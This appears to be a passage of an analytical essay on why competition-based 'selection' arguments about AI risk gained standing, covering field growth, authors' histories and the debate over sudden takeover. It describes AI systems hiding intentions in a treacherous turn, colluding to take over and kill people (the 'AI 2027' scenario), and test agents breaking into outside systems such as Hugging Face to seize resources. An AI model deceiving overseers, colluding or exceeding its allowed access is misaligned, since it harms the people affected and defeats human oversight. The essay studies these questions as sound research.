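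Taken together, these studies might justify a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which would raise a credence of 10% to about 13%. Multiplying separate ratios for each study would exaggerate the effect, because several test the same premise. A trial in which paying customers decided which agents to keep and copy would justify a larger update, upwards if the harmful agents spread and downwards if they died out.

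## New people in the field and people who changed their minds

AI safety has grown quickly since 2022, so newcomers may account for much of the rise in the standing of selection arguments. Headcounts roughly indicate how many people were new, and individuals' careers and statements suggest who changed their minds and why.

### How much of the field is new

In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked on technical safety research and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that these groups had grown to about 600 and 500 full-time equivalents by September 2025. If nobody left, 700 of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025, or 64%, were new. If a tenth of the original members left each year, newcomers would make up nearly three quarters.

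A large composition effect is therefore possible. Suppose the 400 veterans had an average credence of 10% in the selection argument. Newcomers with an average of about 24% would raise the field's average to 19% even if no veteran changed their mind.

But comparing the two estimates probably exaggerates the growth. McAleese guesses the size of each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He knew of more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, so some apparent newcomers were already working at organisations he had not yet listed. His graphs assume that each organisation has had its present size since the year it began. On that assumption, his newer list gives 680 people in the field in 2022. That is too high, since it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010, but the true number probably lies between 680 and his 2022 estimate.

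| Basis for the 2022 figure | Field in 2022 | New by 2025, if nobody left | Non-technical share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate at the time | 400 | 64% | 25% |
| His 2025 list, with every organisation at its present size | 680 | 38% | 43% |

On the higher figure, newcomers would need an average credence of about 34% to lift the field from 10% to 19%.

The total for 2025 is uncertain too. One reader noticed that McAleese had consistently revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the field might be 50% to 100% larger than he thinks. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people McAleese had counted there did relevant work. Such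 errors change the newcomers' share only if they are proportionally larger in one year than in the other.

The mix of work may also have changed, with the non-technical share rising from 25% to 45% on McAleese's estimates. Policy specialists might find selection arguments more natural than engineers do, since they already study competition among firms and states. But a shift of 20 percentage points moves the field's average credence by only a fifth of the gap between the two groups. The average would rise by 5 points only if non-technical workers' credence were about 24 points higher than technical workers', for example 34% against 10%.

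That gap is large, and much of the shift may come from better counting. If the non-technical share was already 43% in 2022, as in the second row of the table, the same gap would raise the average by less than half a point. Some of the growth was real. McAleese found 45 researchers using the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, though people who already did this work may have adopted the label.

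Most newcomers don't seem to have entered the field to study competition among AI systems. McAleese's largest technical categories are the safety of language models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and a miscellaneous group. He lists only two organisations, with 11 full-time workers between them, under "multi-agent alignment". That category misses some relevant people. For example, David Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, but McAleese lists his research group under reinforcement learning. Still, the category would probably be larger if selection arguments had drawn in many newcomers.

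### The main authors were already there

Newcomers could read, cite and fund work on selection, but most of the leading authors had joined the field before 2022.

Andrew Critch trained as a mathematician and worked as an algorithmic stock trader. He was also a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its view that AI built by anything like current methods would almost certainly escape control and kill everyone. By 2020 he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and had written a long research agenda with Krueger. He explained it that year in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*.

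Critch thought extinction was most likely to come from externalities, which are harms that people's activities cause to others, such as air pollution from driving. Companies could build AI systems that serve their own customers well but together damage something that humans need and machines don't. Critch expected industry to work hard on making each system do what its user wants, because that is profitable. He worried more about failures that would be nobody's fault, and compared them to a medical bill that arrives because the doctor, the insurer and the receptionist each assumed someone else had obtained authorisation.

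If Critch ever shared MIRI's usual view, he had moved away from it by 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. His stated reasons concerned incentives and did not depend on any new observation about AI. In his 2019 essay, Paul Christiano likewise argues from how training and competition work.

The other leading authors have similar histories. Dan Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, co-wrote a survey of unsolved problems in machine learning safety in 2021. Jan Kulveit was writing about alignment among multiple agents by 2018.

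David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is the closest to a newcomer. He is a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, and according to Forethought, a research organisation, he took an extended sabbatical to work on alignment at Anthropic. But Kulveit was already arguing for the paper's ideas, and Duvenaud's arrival can't explain Critch and Hendrycks's earlier work.

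Long-standing members of the field had also heard the argument before 2022. In November 2020 Critch published a post on which areas of AI research matter for existential safety, ranking some popular ones low. His post on multipolar failure followed in March 2021, and both posts drew many comments. Critch complained that Christiano and others took him to be telling people not to work on alignment. Another researcher thought technical people would still do more good working on alignment than on the problems Critch described.

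Anyone who followed that discussion and now takes selection more seriously has therefore probably changed their mind for some reason other than a new argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* added material about states and culture, so a reader of Critch could have found something new in it. But Kulveit reports that some people dismissed the paper as Christiano's old story about systems that seek influence.

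### What machine learning researchers knew

Many newcomers come from machine learning, where few people knew the older arguments about AI risk well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Two thirds were academics, mostly authors of conference papers, and about a tenth were safety researchers. Field asked how familiar they were with four ideas:

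- A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.
- For scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%.
- For instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek resources whatever the goal, it was 63%.
- For coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, it was 77%.

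By contrast, only 2% were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

Instrumental convergence is mainly part of the sudden-takeover argument, and Field did not ask about selection. His results suggest that many researchers could encounter Hendrycks's paper or *Gradual Disempowerment* without already being committed to the idea that one system will dominate. Such a newcomer would accept selection arguments more easily than a veteran who had spent ten years thinking about sudden takeover.

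Growth would not automatically make people in the field more worried, though. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. If the people who joined had been machine learning researchers chosen at random, the field's average credence in most AI risks would probably have fallen. It rose only if the people who joined were unusually worried or became worried later.

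People familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers.

Some outsiders had reached a version of the selection argument on their own. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent gave an answer close to the institution version, saying the danger came less from rogue AI than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as rising inequality and autonomous weapons. Critch told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that a substantial share of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought extinction was obvious "from evolutionary perspective", because people were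 building their own successors.

These researchers could have carried the argument into the field. But those Critch described thought nothing could be done, so they had little reason to take a job in AI safety. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and people who answer surveys about AI risk are likely to be more interested in it than most.

Field also tested whether a short reading could change people's minds. He gave each participant one of four passages and asked how much they agreed with nine statements before and after reading it. The passages included Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 for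 each passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also a weak test of how a long paper or months of conversation might change someone's views.

### Economists, philosophers and biologists

Evolutionary biologists and economists study selection and competition professionally, but the argument was revived mostly by computer scientists and mathematicians, with some help from others. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* credits Thomas Krendl Gilbert with interdisciplinary feedback and input on its central concept. The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2001 model is among the earliest work on the subject, also continued to contribute ideas.

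In an August 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Duvenaud described one of Hanson's arguments about culture. In the past, a society with a sufficiently harmful culture tended to lose out to its neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that, as he tells it, believed in neither violence nor sex. Hanson worries that a single, rich global culture faces much less of this pressure and can drift in a bad direction. Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing the cultural part of "Gradual Disempowerment".

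Most of the specialists who took up the argument after 2022 were critics. Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in April 2023, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich later compared AI development to dog breeding. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, ran a fellowship for philosophers, and some fellows drafted a paper on whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several. The most supportive specialists were the biologists Müller and Szathmáry, whose paper with Steels came out in 2026.

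All of this came after Hendrycks's paper, so it cannot have started the revival. It may still have raised the argument's standing, because a dispute in a leading scientific journal draws in people who would never read an alignment forum. The critics also made the argument more precise by asking who does the selecting and what customers reward, but they gave little reason to become more confident in it.

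Most economists did not take up selection arguments. In early 2025, Kulveit thought that probably fewer than ten took the version about institutions seriously. Duvenaud complained to his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that economists tend to build models in which machines complement human workers and to treat anything beyond that as unimaginable. He called himself an amateur in these subjects and hoped his "insultingly naive" analysis would provoke sociologists, historians and economists into doing it better.

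Economists argue from the principle of comparative advantage that even a machine that is better than people at everything should concentrate on what it does best, leaving some work that people can profitably do. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but replies that hiring people also has costs, such as mistakes and delays. Firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds, he says, even at a dollar an hour. Even if people could find work, the wages might be too low to live on. The disagreement is partly about how large the costs of hiring people would become, which economists could study. Until more of them do, their absence is weak evidence about whether the argument is right.

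### What people say moved them

Hendrycks said he had largely written his paper in 2022, although its submission on 28 March 2023, in the middle of the chatbot race, makes it look like a response to that race. Ten weeks after submitting it, he explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that he had waited for "more of an arms race type of dynamic" so that readers would find the paper plausible.

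The race therefore influenced when the paper came out and how people received it, but probably did not give Hendrycks the idea. ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of 2022, so he must have added the passage on its jailbreaks late. His remark also weakens any argument from timing, because if authors hold papers back until events make them convincing, the papers will appear around the same time as the events even if the events changed no author's mind.

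Hendrycks gave one motive for writing that had nothing to do with the race. Many accounts of AI risk depend on a treacherous turn, in which a system hides its intentions until it can seize power. Hendrycks wondered how much danger would remain if researchers learned to see inside AI systems well enough to catch this. He thought a great deal would, mostly because of competition. He was responding to a gap in existing theory, much as Critch had when he asked which problems industry would leave unsolved.

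Duvenaud's reasons are mainly historical. He told Wiblin that liberal democracies treated people well because countries needed educated, free citizens to compete. He also pointed to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and to kings who began with absolute power and ended as figureheads.

These examples partly answer the objection that the owners of AI systems would remain in control, because they show that people can lose control despite having formal ownership and authority. But the aristocrats and kings lost influence to other people, so the history does not show that everyone could lose it at once.

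Duvenaud puts the chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70% to 80%, mainly because competition has forced every other species to change beyond recognition or die out. He would lower that to 5% or 10% if he thought that competition producing new kinds of beings was good in itself. So two people could make the same predictions about selection and report very different probabilities of doom.

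Duvenaud came to give the selection argument more weight and worked on its institution version, but he remains as concerned about a sudden takeover as before. He still thinks researchers should do much more to prevent an abrupt loss of control. He thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment and ends with an alignment failure or a faster takeover.

Kulveit has written about people who did not change their minds. During a year and a half of conversations about disempowerment, he kept hearing the same replies. When he said automation would take away people's economic power, they answered that the state would redistribute the money. When he said the state would need its citizens less, they appealed to culture and democratic institutions. When he raised cultural change, they went back to economics or government. Others changed the subject to more familiar AI risks, or said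 future AI systems would solve the problem.

He suspects that incentives play a part. Careers, grants and professional networks had formed around other ways of thinking about AI risk, and a subject that crosses several disciplines is hard to pitch in a grant proposal. AI companies had planned to succeed by controlling the technology, and had little to gain from an argument that control might not be enough. He cites as an example an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which discusses cures for diseases in detail but is vague about how an economy would work once human labour is obsolete.

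If Kulveit is right, rewards worked against the institution version until at least early 2025. That would make them a poor explanation of why he and his colleagues wrote their paper, though they could have helped it spread later. But he says himself that his account is a personal impression, and it makes disagreement look like something to explain rather than answer. Someone who replies that governments can tax AI profits may be raising a fair objection. Kulveit's answer to that objection works only if the economy, the state and culture would all fail together, which is the point in dispute.

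A technical alignment researcher who replied to Kulveit described a change of mind unusually clearly. The researcher had not read *Gradual Disempowerment* but had heard similar arguments from a colleague in October 2024. The arguments seemed important and unlike earlier thinking about AI risk, and the researcher did not know how to refute them. No experiment or event prompted the change. By the standard set out earlier, this is a reasonable response to a new argument. But it is only one person's account, and people who agree with a post are more likely to leave a friendly comment under it.

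Accounts like these probably overstate the influence of arguments. None of the people quoted here mentions money or fashion as a reason for taking selection seriously. They would leave these out even if they had been influenced by them, so the omission is hardly evidence either way.

Admissions deserve more trust when they don't make the speaker look good. Hendrycks had little to gain by saying that he had timed his paper for effect. The alignment researcher admitted to an impulse to dismiss the new arguments, because they had plenty of ideas for technical work and none for dealing with disempowerment. The researcher decided to continue with technical alignment, but suggested that others in the field consider working on disempowerment. McAleese's categories would put this researcher in technical safety both before and after the conversation, so a headcount can miss a real change of mind.

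## How the standing of sudden-takeover arguments changed

By the end of 2020, many researchers had lost confidence in a sudden jump by a single system. The dispute over whether catastrophe was nearly certain came between 2022 and 2024, and neither side won it. Selection arguments may have gained standing because their main rival lost it, but the explanation that researchers gave up MIRI-style pessimism, with its near-certainty of doom, and turned to selection treats these two changes as one.

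### The shift before 2022

Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the earlier change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). On his reading, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combined a focus on the alignment problem with the assumption that AI capabilities would jump, and concluded that existential catastrophe was likely. A system that leaps far ahead can overpower all the others. Its makers cannot learn from smaller failures, and it can hide its aims until it is too strong to stop. With gradual progress, weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and get caught.

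By 2019 people were giving other reasons to worry about AI. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued, without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities, that misaligned systems throughout the economy could make human values fade from prominence. Others pointed to misuse, war between great powers and "value erosion from competition". The last is close to a selection argument, and people were already raising it four years before Hendrycks's paper. But Adamczewski thought that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the older ones, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale.

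One reader of the essay suggested that some people were already worried about misuse in 2010, but that the community did not then count them as members. If so, the arguments changed partly because the community came to include such people. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, another essay from 2019, considers what it means when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons. Under some explanations of the change, it is weak evidence against the importance of the work. The change may also be harmless, if readers had misunderstood the early proponents or the proponents had overemphasised some of their beliefs.

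Doubts about the classic case were easy to find by the summer of 2020. In the July 2020 interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel discussed the "brain in a box" picture of AI and what follows if progress is smooth.

A month later Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed the field. They wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of these was to have been the cause:

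- "Superintelligence": a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking: many AI systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. This comes from the second part of Christiano's 2019 essay.
- Easily measured goals: AI systems pursue what people can measure rather than what they care about, as in the first part of the essay.
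- War: developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic.
- Misuse: somebody uses AI to cause the catastrophe on purpose.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the results, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, concluded that researchers' concerns had "diversified a lot".

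Takeover by misaligned AI was still a central worry. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined 50%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians, and every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. The 69% figure relies on people's memory of their earlier views and leaves out anyone who had quit.

None of the five is a pure selection scenario. Influence-seeking comes closest, because training favours systems that seek influence, but its description does not mention competition between companies or between AI systems. A researcher who feared competition most would have had to choose "other". That category got the highest median, but most of the scenarios described under it had no public write-up, and some were variations on the first three.

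The single-system scenario had therefore lost much of its influence two and a half years before Hendrycks published. If that had been enough to restore the standing of selection arguments, it should have done so by 2021. Critch's post on multipolar failure came out that March and drew a lively discussion, perhaps because readers no longer assumed that one system would dominate. But three years later, the AI Impacts list still named only Hanson in support of the argument.

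### Why a larger share of the risk is not evidence

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of an AI takeover at 20% and the risk of catastrophe through selection at 5%, and treats them as separate outcomes. Selection then makes up a fifth of the total risk of 25%. After reading good criticism of takeover arguments, the researcher lowers the takeover risk to 5% and leaves the selection risk unchanged. Selection now makes up half of the total, although the researcher has learned nothing that supports selection arguments and is less worried about AI overall.

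In the 2020 survey, this researcher would have been indistinguishable from one who had found new evidence for selection. Respondents judged causes on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened, so lowering one answer meant raising others. Likewise, respondents who came to take war and misuse more seriously would have had to lower "Superintelligence" even if they found it as plausible as ever. Clarke and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the 69%.

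A larger share of the total risk can still be a good reason to work on a problem. If nearly everyone in the field works on takeover, and takeover now makes up half of the risk instead of four fifths, some of them should probably switch to selection. Papers and grants on selection could then multiply for a sensible reason while everyone's credence in the selection risk stayed at 5%.

A rival's fall can also raise the probability of a selection catastrophe itself, because a takeover that comes first leaves no time for one. Let t be the probability of such a takeover, and s the probability of a selection catastrophe if no takeover comes first:

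risk from selection = (1 − t) × s

With t at 20% and s at 6.25%, the risk from selection is 5%, as in the example. If t falls to 5%, that risk rises slightly, to about 5.9%.

The increase would be much larger for somebody who had been almost certain of doom. If t falls from 95% to 20%, the risk from selection rises from about 0.3% to 5%, a 16-fold increase. So if many people had abandoned MIRI's view, selection could have come to look far more dangerous, for good reasons. But few people in the field had been almost certain of doom. Astral Codex Ten reports that the median researcher in the 2020 survey put the chance of any AI-related existential catastrophe at roughly 10%. Even if all of that risk came from takeover and then fell to zero, the risk from selection would rise by only a ninth.

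### The dispute over near-certain doom

MIRI's pessimism became more prominent in 2022. On April Fools' Day, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity would almost certainly not survive and suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved the odds. In June he followed it with the 43-point "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He argued that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, that training in safe conditions will not carry over to dangerous ones, and that nobody can tell from a very capable system's behaviour whether it is deceiving them.

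One of the 43 points conflicts directly with the agent version. Yudkowsky claims that any group of sufficiently intelligent AI systems can probably act as a single agent, even if people try to play them off against one another. If he is right, competition among AI systems stops at about the time they become most dangerous, and the result is much the same as if there had been only one system. Selection could still shape the systems before then, but it would not be the final cause of people losing control.

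Christiano answered the same month in "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI systems might well disempower humanity deliberately and irreversibly. But he objected that Yudkowsky conflated the claim that people get only one critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before it. Christiano also expected weaker AI systems to speed up research, including alignment research, before any system could overpower everyone.

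In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then responded to the whole list. They mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They disagreed most about the need for a "pivotal act", a drastic step by a few people to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. They were split on whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI and whether many agents would act as one. They also noticed that team members often accepted a point as Yudkowsky stated it but not the danger he drew from it, so someone can agree with much of "AGI Ruin" and still be far less pessimistic than he is.

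In November 2022 the team published its own view. *Threat Model Literature Review* covers ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Eight end with a misaligned system that seeks power. In the other two, Critch's story and the first part of Christiano's essay, the harm comes from many systems interacting. The reviewers found Critch's account plausible because society already has similar trouble with, for example, fossil fuel companies. As a weakness, they listed commenters' objection that such failures would not be existential if each AI system did what its own user wanted. Critics later raised much the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

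MIRI contributed the "sharp left turn", a scenario described by Nate Soares in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields and the techniques that had kept it aligned stop working. The reviewers found little explicit argument for this scenario, heavy reliance on an analogy with human intelligence, and little sign of such turns in machine learning so far.

But the team did not adopt selection arguments. *Clarifying AI X-risk* describes the scenario the team thought most likely, in which developers scale up existing methods and train a model on human feedback. The model ends up planning towards a goal nobody intended, seeks power and hides the fact, and society responds inadequately to the warning signs. The team admits that it had not analysed risks from multiple interacting systems much. Its choice of scenario is the clearest evidence against the idea that selection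 arguments filled a gap left by MIRI, because it shows that researchers who doubted sudden takeover turned to a gradual version of takeover instead.

Readers seem to have been more interested in the DeepMind alignment team's verdict on "AGI Ruin" than in the team's own scenario. Vika (2022) collects the team's posts in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, and the website shows 395 points for the verdict and 127 for the scenario.

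### The optimists and MIRI's answers

The more radical criticism came later, in March 2023, when the researcher Quintin Pope published a long list of objections to an interview with Yudkowsky. MIRI often compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced a species that uses contraception. Pope replied that evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, through genes that set up a learning brain, whereas developers adjust the network that produces an AI system's behaviour. He argued that human learning within a lifetime would be a better comparison.

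Pope and Nora Belrose went further that autumn in "AI Is Easy to Control". They pointed out that developers can read and alter every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. In early 2024 they attacked the argument that a trained system will probably scheme because many more possible systems are schemers than are honest. By similar counting, we would expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, but they usually don't.

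Alex Turner's criticism carried particular weight because he had done some of the best-known mathematical work on the other side. In 2021 he and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. People cited this result as support for the view that AI systems will seek power. By 2024 he was telling readers not to use the theorems that way, because they describe policies that are optimal for a reward, and he does not think training produces systems that try to maximise their reward.

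MIRI had answers to much of this. "AGI Ruin" had already argued that being able to read the numbers in a network is not the same as understanding them. When people pointed out that language models grasp human values rather well, Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a clever AI to understand what people want, but doubted that it would care. He does not think good behaviour by today's models settles the matter either, because he expects the worst problems to appear only in more capable systems.

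This makes the dispute hard to resolve by observation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that current models would behave well if the optimists are right, and a 70% chance if MIRI is right. Someone who starts out undecided and sees them behave well should lower their credence in MIRI's view from 50% to about 44%. A person who went from near-certainty to near-dismissal because chatbots behave well was overreacting.

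The philosopher David Thorstad has since given a more careful version of the sceptical case. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
2. Many agents will therefore seek power.
3. They will seek so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

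Thorstad thinks proponents of takeover arguments mostly defend the claim that power would help AI systems achieve many goals, when they need to show that the systems would go as far as taking over. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He grants that some misalignment is likely, but misalignment can be as minor as overvaluing green tea.

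Thorstad's evidence about actual AI systems is weaker. Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments faster. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said it would not, and gave the right moral reasons. MIRI would say this shows only that the model knows the right answer. A chatbot's answer is also weak evidence of what a capable agent would do in the middle of a long task.

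Thorstad's objection mostly does not apply to selection arguments. Hendrycks's argument does not require most agents to want power, because competition can make a rare trait common. Thorstad's criticism could therefore lower someone's credence in takeover without changing their credence in selection, as in the example with 20% and 5%.

Pope and Belrose's case, by contrast, counts against both arguments. If developers can easily find and remove unwanted traits, they can also keep up with those that competition introduces. In the invented market of strict and lax agents, a high enough correction rate eliminated the lax ones. Anyone who became less afraid of takeover for this reason should also have become less afraid of the agent version, unless they thought competition would stop companies from making the corrections.

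### Whether anyone swapped one argument for the other

The dates don't fit this explanation well. Hendrycks wrote most of his paper in 2022, when MIRI's view was getting more attention than ever, and submitted it a week after Pope's objections appeared. He asked what danger would remain without a treacherous turn, so the prominence of takeover arguments probably contributed more to his paper than their decline did.

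*Gradual Disempowerment* came out late enough for criticisms of sudden-takeover arguments to have had an effect. But Kulveit and colleagues complained in the paper that sudden takeover still got much of the attention, so they did not think the idea had gone away.

The best-known advocates of selection arguments had not become optimists about AI in general. Hendrycks still thought doom very likely, and Duvenaud was no less worried about a sudden takeover than before. The explanation would fit better if many people had given up MIRI's view and then taken up selection arguments. Critch, who once worked at MIRI, is the closest example, but he had made the move by 2020.

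In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The institute had become more pessimistic about its own field, so a decline in its technical papers would be poor evidence that its view was fading.

### Takeover arguments since 2025

Mainstream technical work remained focused on misalignment. In an April 2025 paper on AGI safety, Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, are the closest to selection, but the paper's technical approaches address only misuse and misalignment.

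The idea of an AI takeover also reached a much larger public in 2025. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of the next few years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research and finds signs that its latest system is misaligned, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending OpenBrain carries on, and the American and Chinese systems eventually make a deal, build a joint successor, and kill nearly everyone. In the other ending the company slows down and regains control of its AI, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

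"AI 2027" is a takeover story, though it depends heavily on competition. Rivalry explains why OpenBrain doesn't stop, and the deal between the two AI systems illustrates Yudkowsky's point about many agents acting as one. This weakens the link between the AI race and the revival of selection arguments, because a reader who saw companies racing in 2023 had reason both to take selection more seriously and to fear that somebody would rush a misaligned system into use.

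In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They call for an international halt. The book presents MIRI-style pessimism without softening it, and it came out two months after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared at a major machine learning conference. Both arguments were gaining attention in 2025, which fits better with a growing interest in every kind of AI risk than with one argument rising because the other fell. However, sales are a poor guide to what researchers believe, and the book could have persuaded the public without persuading specialists.

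A survey gives some evidence that specialists were turning to other risks. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in the field rated whether various risks should get more or less of the field's effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, slightly towards less effort. Takeover by humans who use AI, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, averaged +0.78. The participants were not a random sample, and some had read essays arguing for exactly this change before they answered. Within these limits, the result suggests that people who wanted to move effort away from misaligned AI wanted it to go to a risk closer to misuse than to selection.

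Later that year, AI agents under test at more than one company reached real systems belonging to outside organisations, and the developers then paused some of their training. Some of these cases reflect how people set up the tests more than how the agents tend to behave. If a company misconfigures a hacking exercise and the agent attacks a real target, the agent may only have been following instructions. Cases in which agents went beyond their task, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face, are better evidence about the agents. In that intrusion, they took control of resources that nobody had offered them because doing so was useful for something else, as instrumental convergence predicts.

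These incidents support takeover arguments more than selection arguments. They make Thorstad's second claim more credible, since some agents do seek access they were never given, but they are far from establishing the third. They also slightly support Yudkowsky's point about coordination, because hundreds of agents joined in. But about 500 did not, and the agents were all working on the same company's test, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether rival companies' systems would work together. There is also no sign that the agents that broke in spread faster than the others, as selection would require.

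A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable for the takeover argument, and one close to 1 for selection. For the researcher who had come down to 5% for each, the incidents should raise takeover to about 7% and leave selection where it is, so selection's share of the total falls from 50% to about 41%. In a survey that measured only shares, this would look like a loss of faith in selection.

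## Government interest and arguments that officials can use

Governments paid little attention to existential risk from AI before 2023. When officials began to ask what the danger was and what they could do about it, some arguments gave them more to work with than others. Selection arguments may have gained standing because they suited this new audience. The explanation has three steps:

1. Governments become interested in AI risk and look for advice.
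2. Officials find an argument about competition easier to use than one about what a future AI system will want. Ministries have economists, regulators and laws for dealing with pollution or price-fixing, but no experience with the goals of a hypothetical mind.
3. Researchers who want to influence officials, and the funders who pay them, favour arguments of the first kind. More people then write about selection, whether or not they find it any more probable.

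If all three steps held, work on selection should have followed official interest, and official texts should give competition a prominent place. Researchers should have changed both what they study and the words they use.

### Before and after officials took an interest

Hendrycks submitted his paper in March 2023, seven months before 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Official demand therefore cannot have prompted the paper, although Hendrycks may have anticipated it.

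Hendrycks says in his first footnote that the paper is for a wide audience because he thinks the topic matters to everyone. That audience includes officials, but he did not write mainly for them. His section on regulation takes up about one of the paper's 34 pages. He proposes regulating AI the way the United States regulates aviation, where fatalities on commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years, and cites arms treaties to show that rival countries can agree on limits. He gives more space to ideas that no ministry could easily enact, such as a "Leviathan" of cooperating AI systems that restrain selfish ones. One of his three closing recommendations is to avoid giving AI systems rights for several decades.

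On 31 May 2023, Hendrycks retold the argument for readers of *Time* magazine in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023). The story of fading oversight is now about a chief executive who gradually hands a company over to an AI assistant. As a real example, he cites social media platforms, which keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and discontinue the rest. He no longer mentions the Leviathan. His remedies now begin with addressing the lack of regulation, and he asks governments to fund safety research.

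The third step predicts a change like this, but the move to a magazine could also explain it, since magazine readers would have little use for the technical proposals. A clearer case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Under the heading "Erosion of Control", they describe managers who, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", hand decisions to AI because their competitors have done so. The passage attributes this to market pressure and does not mention Darwin. The paper also presents it as only one of three routes to losing control, alongside someone deliberately releasing a powerful system and automated AI research advancing faster than its safeguards.

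Hendrycks had held this view since at least 2022, so this shows only that he restated it for people concerned with national strategy. Restating an argument for new readers can increase its standing, but it doesn't explain why Hendrycks first took up selection.

### What the UK wrote for the summit

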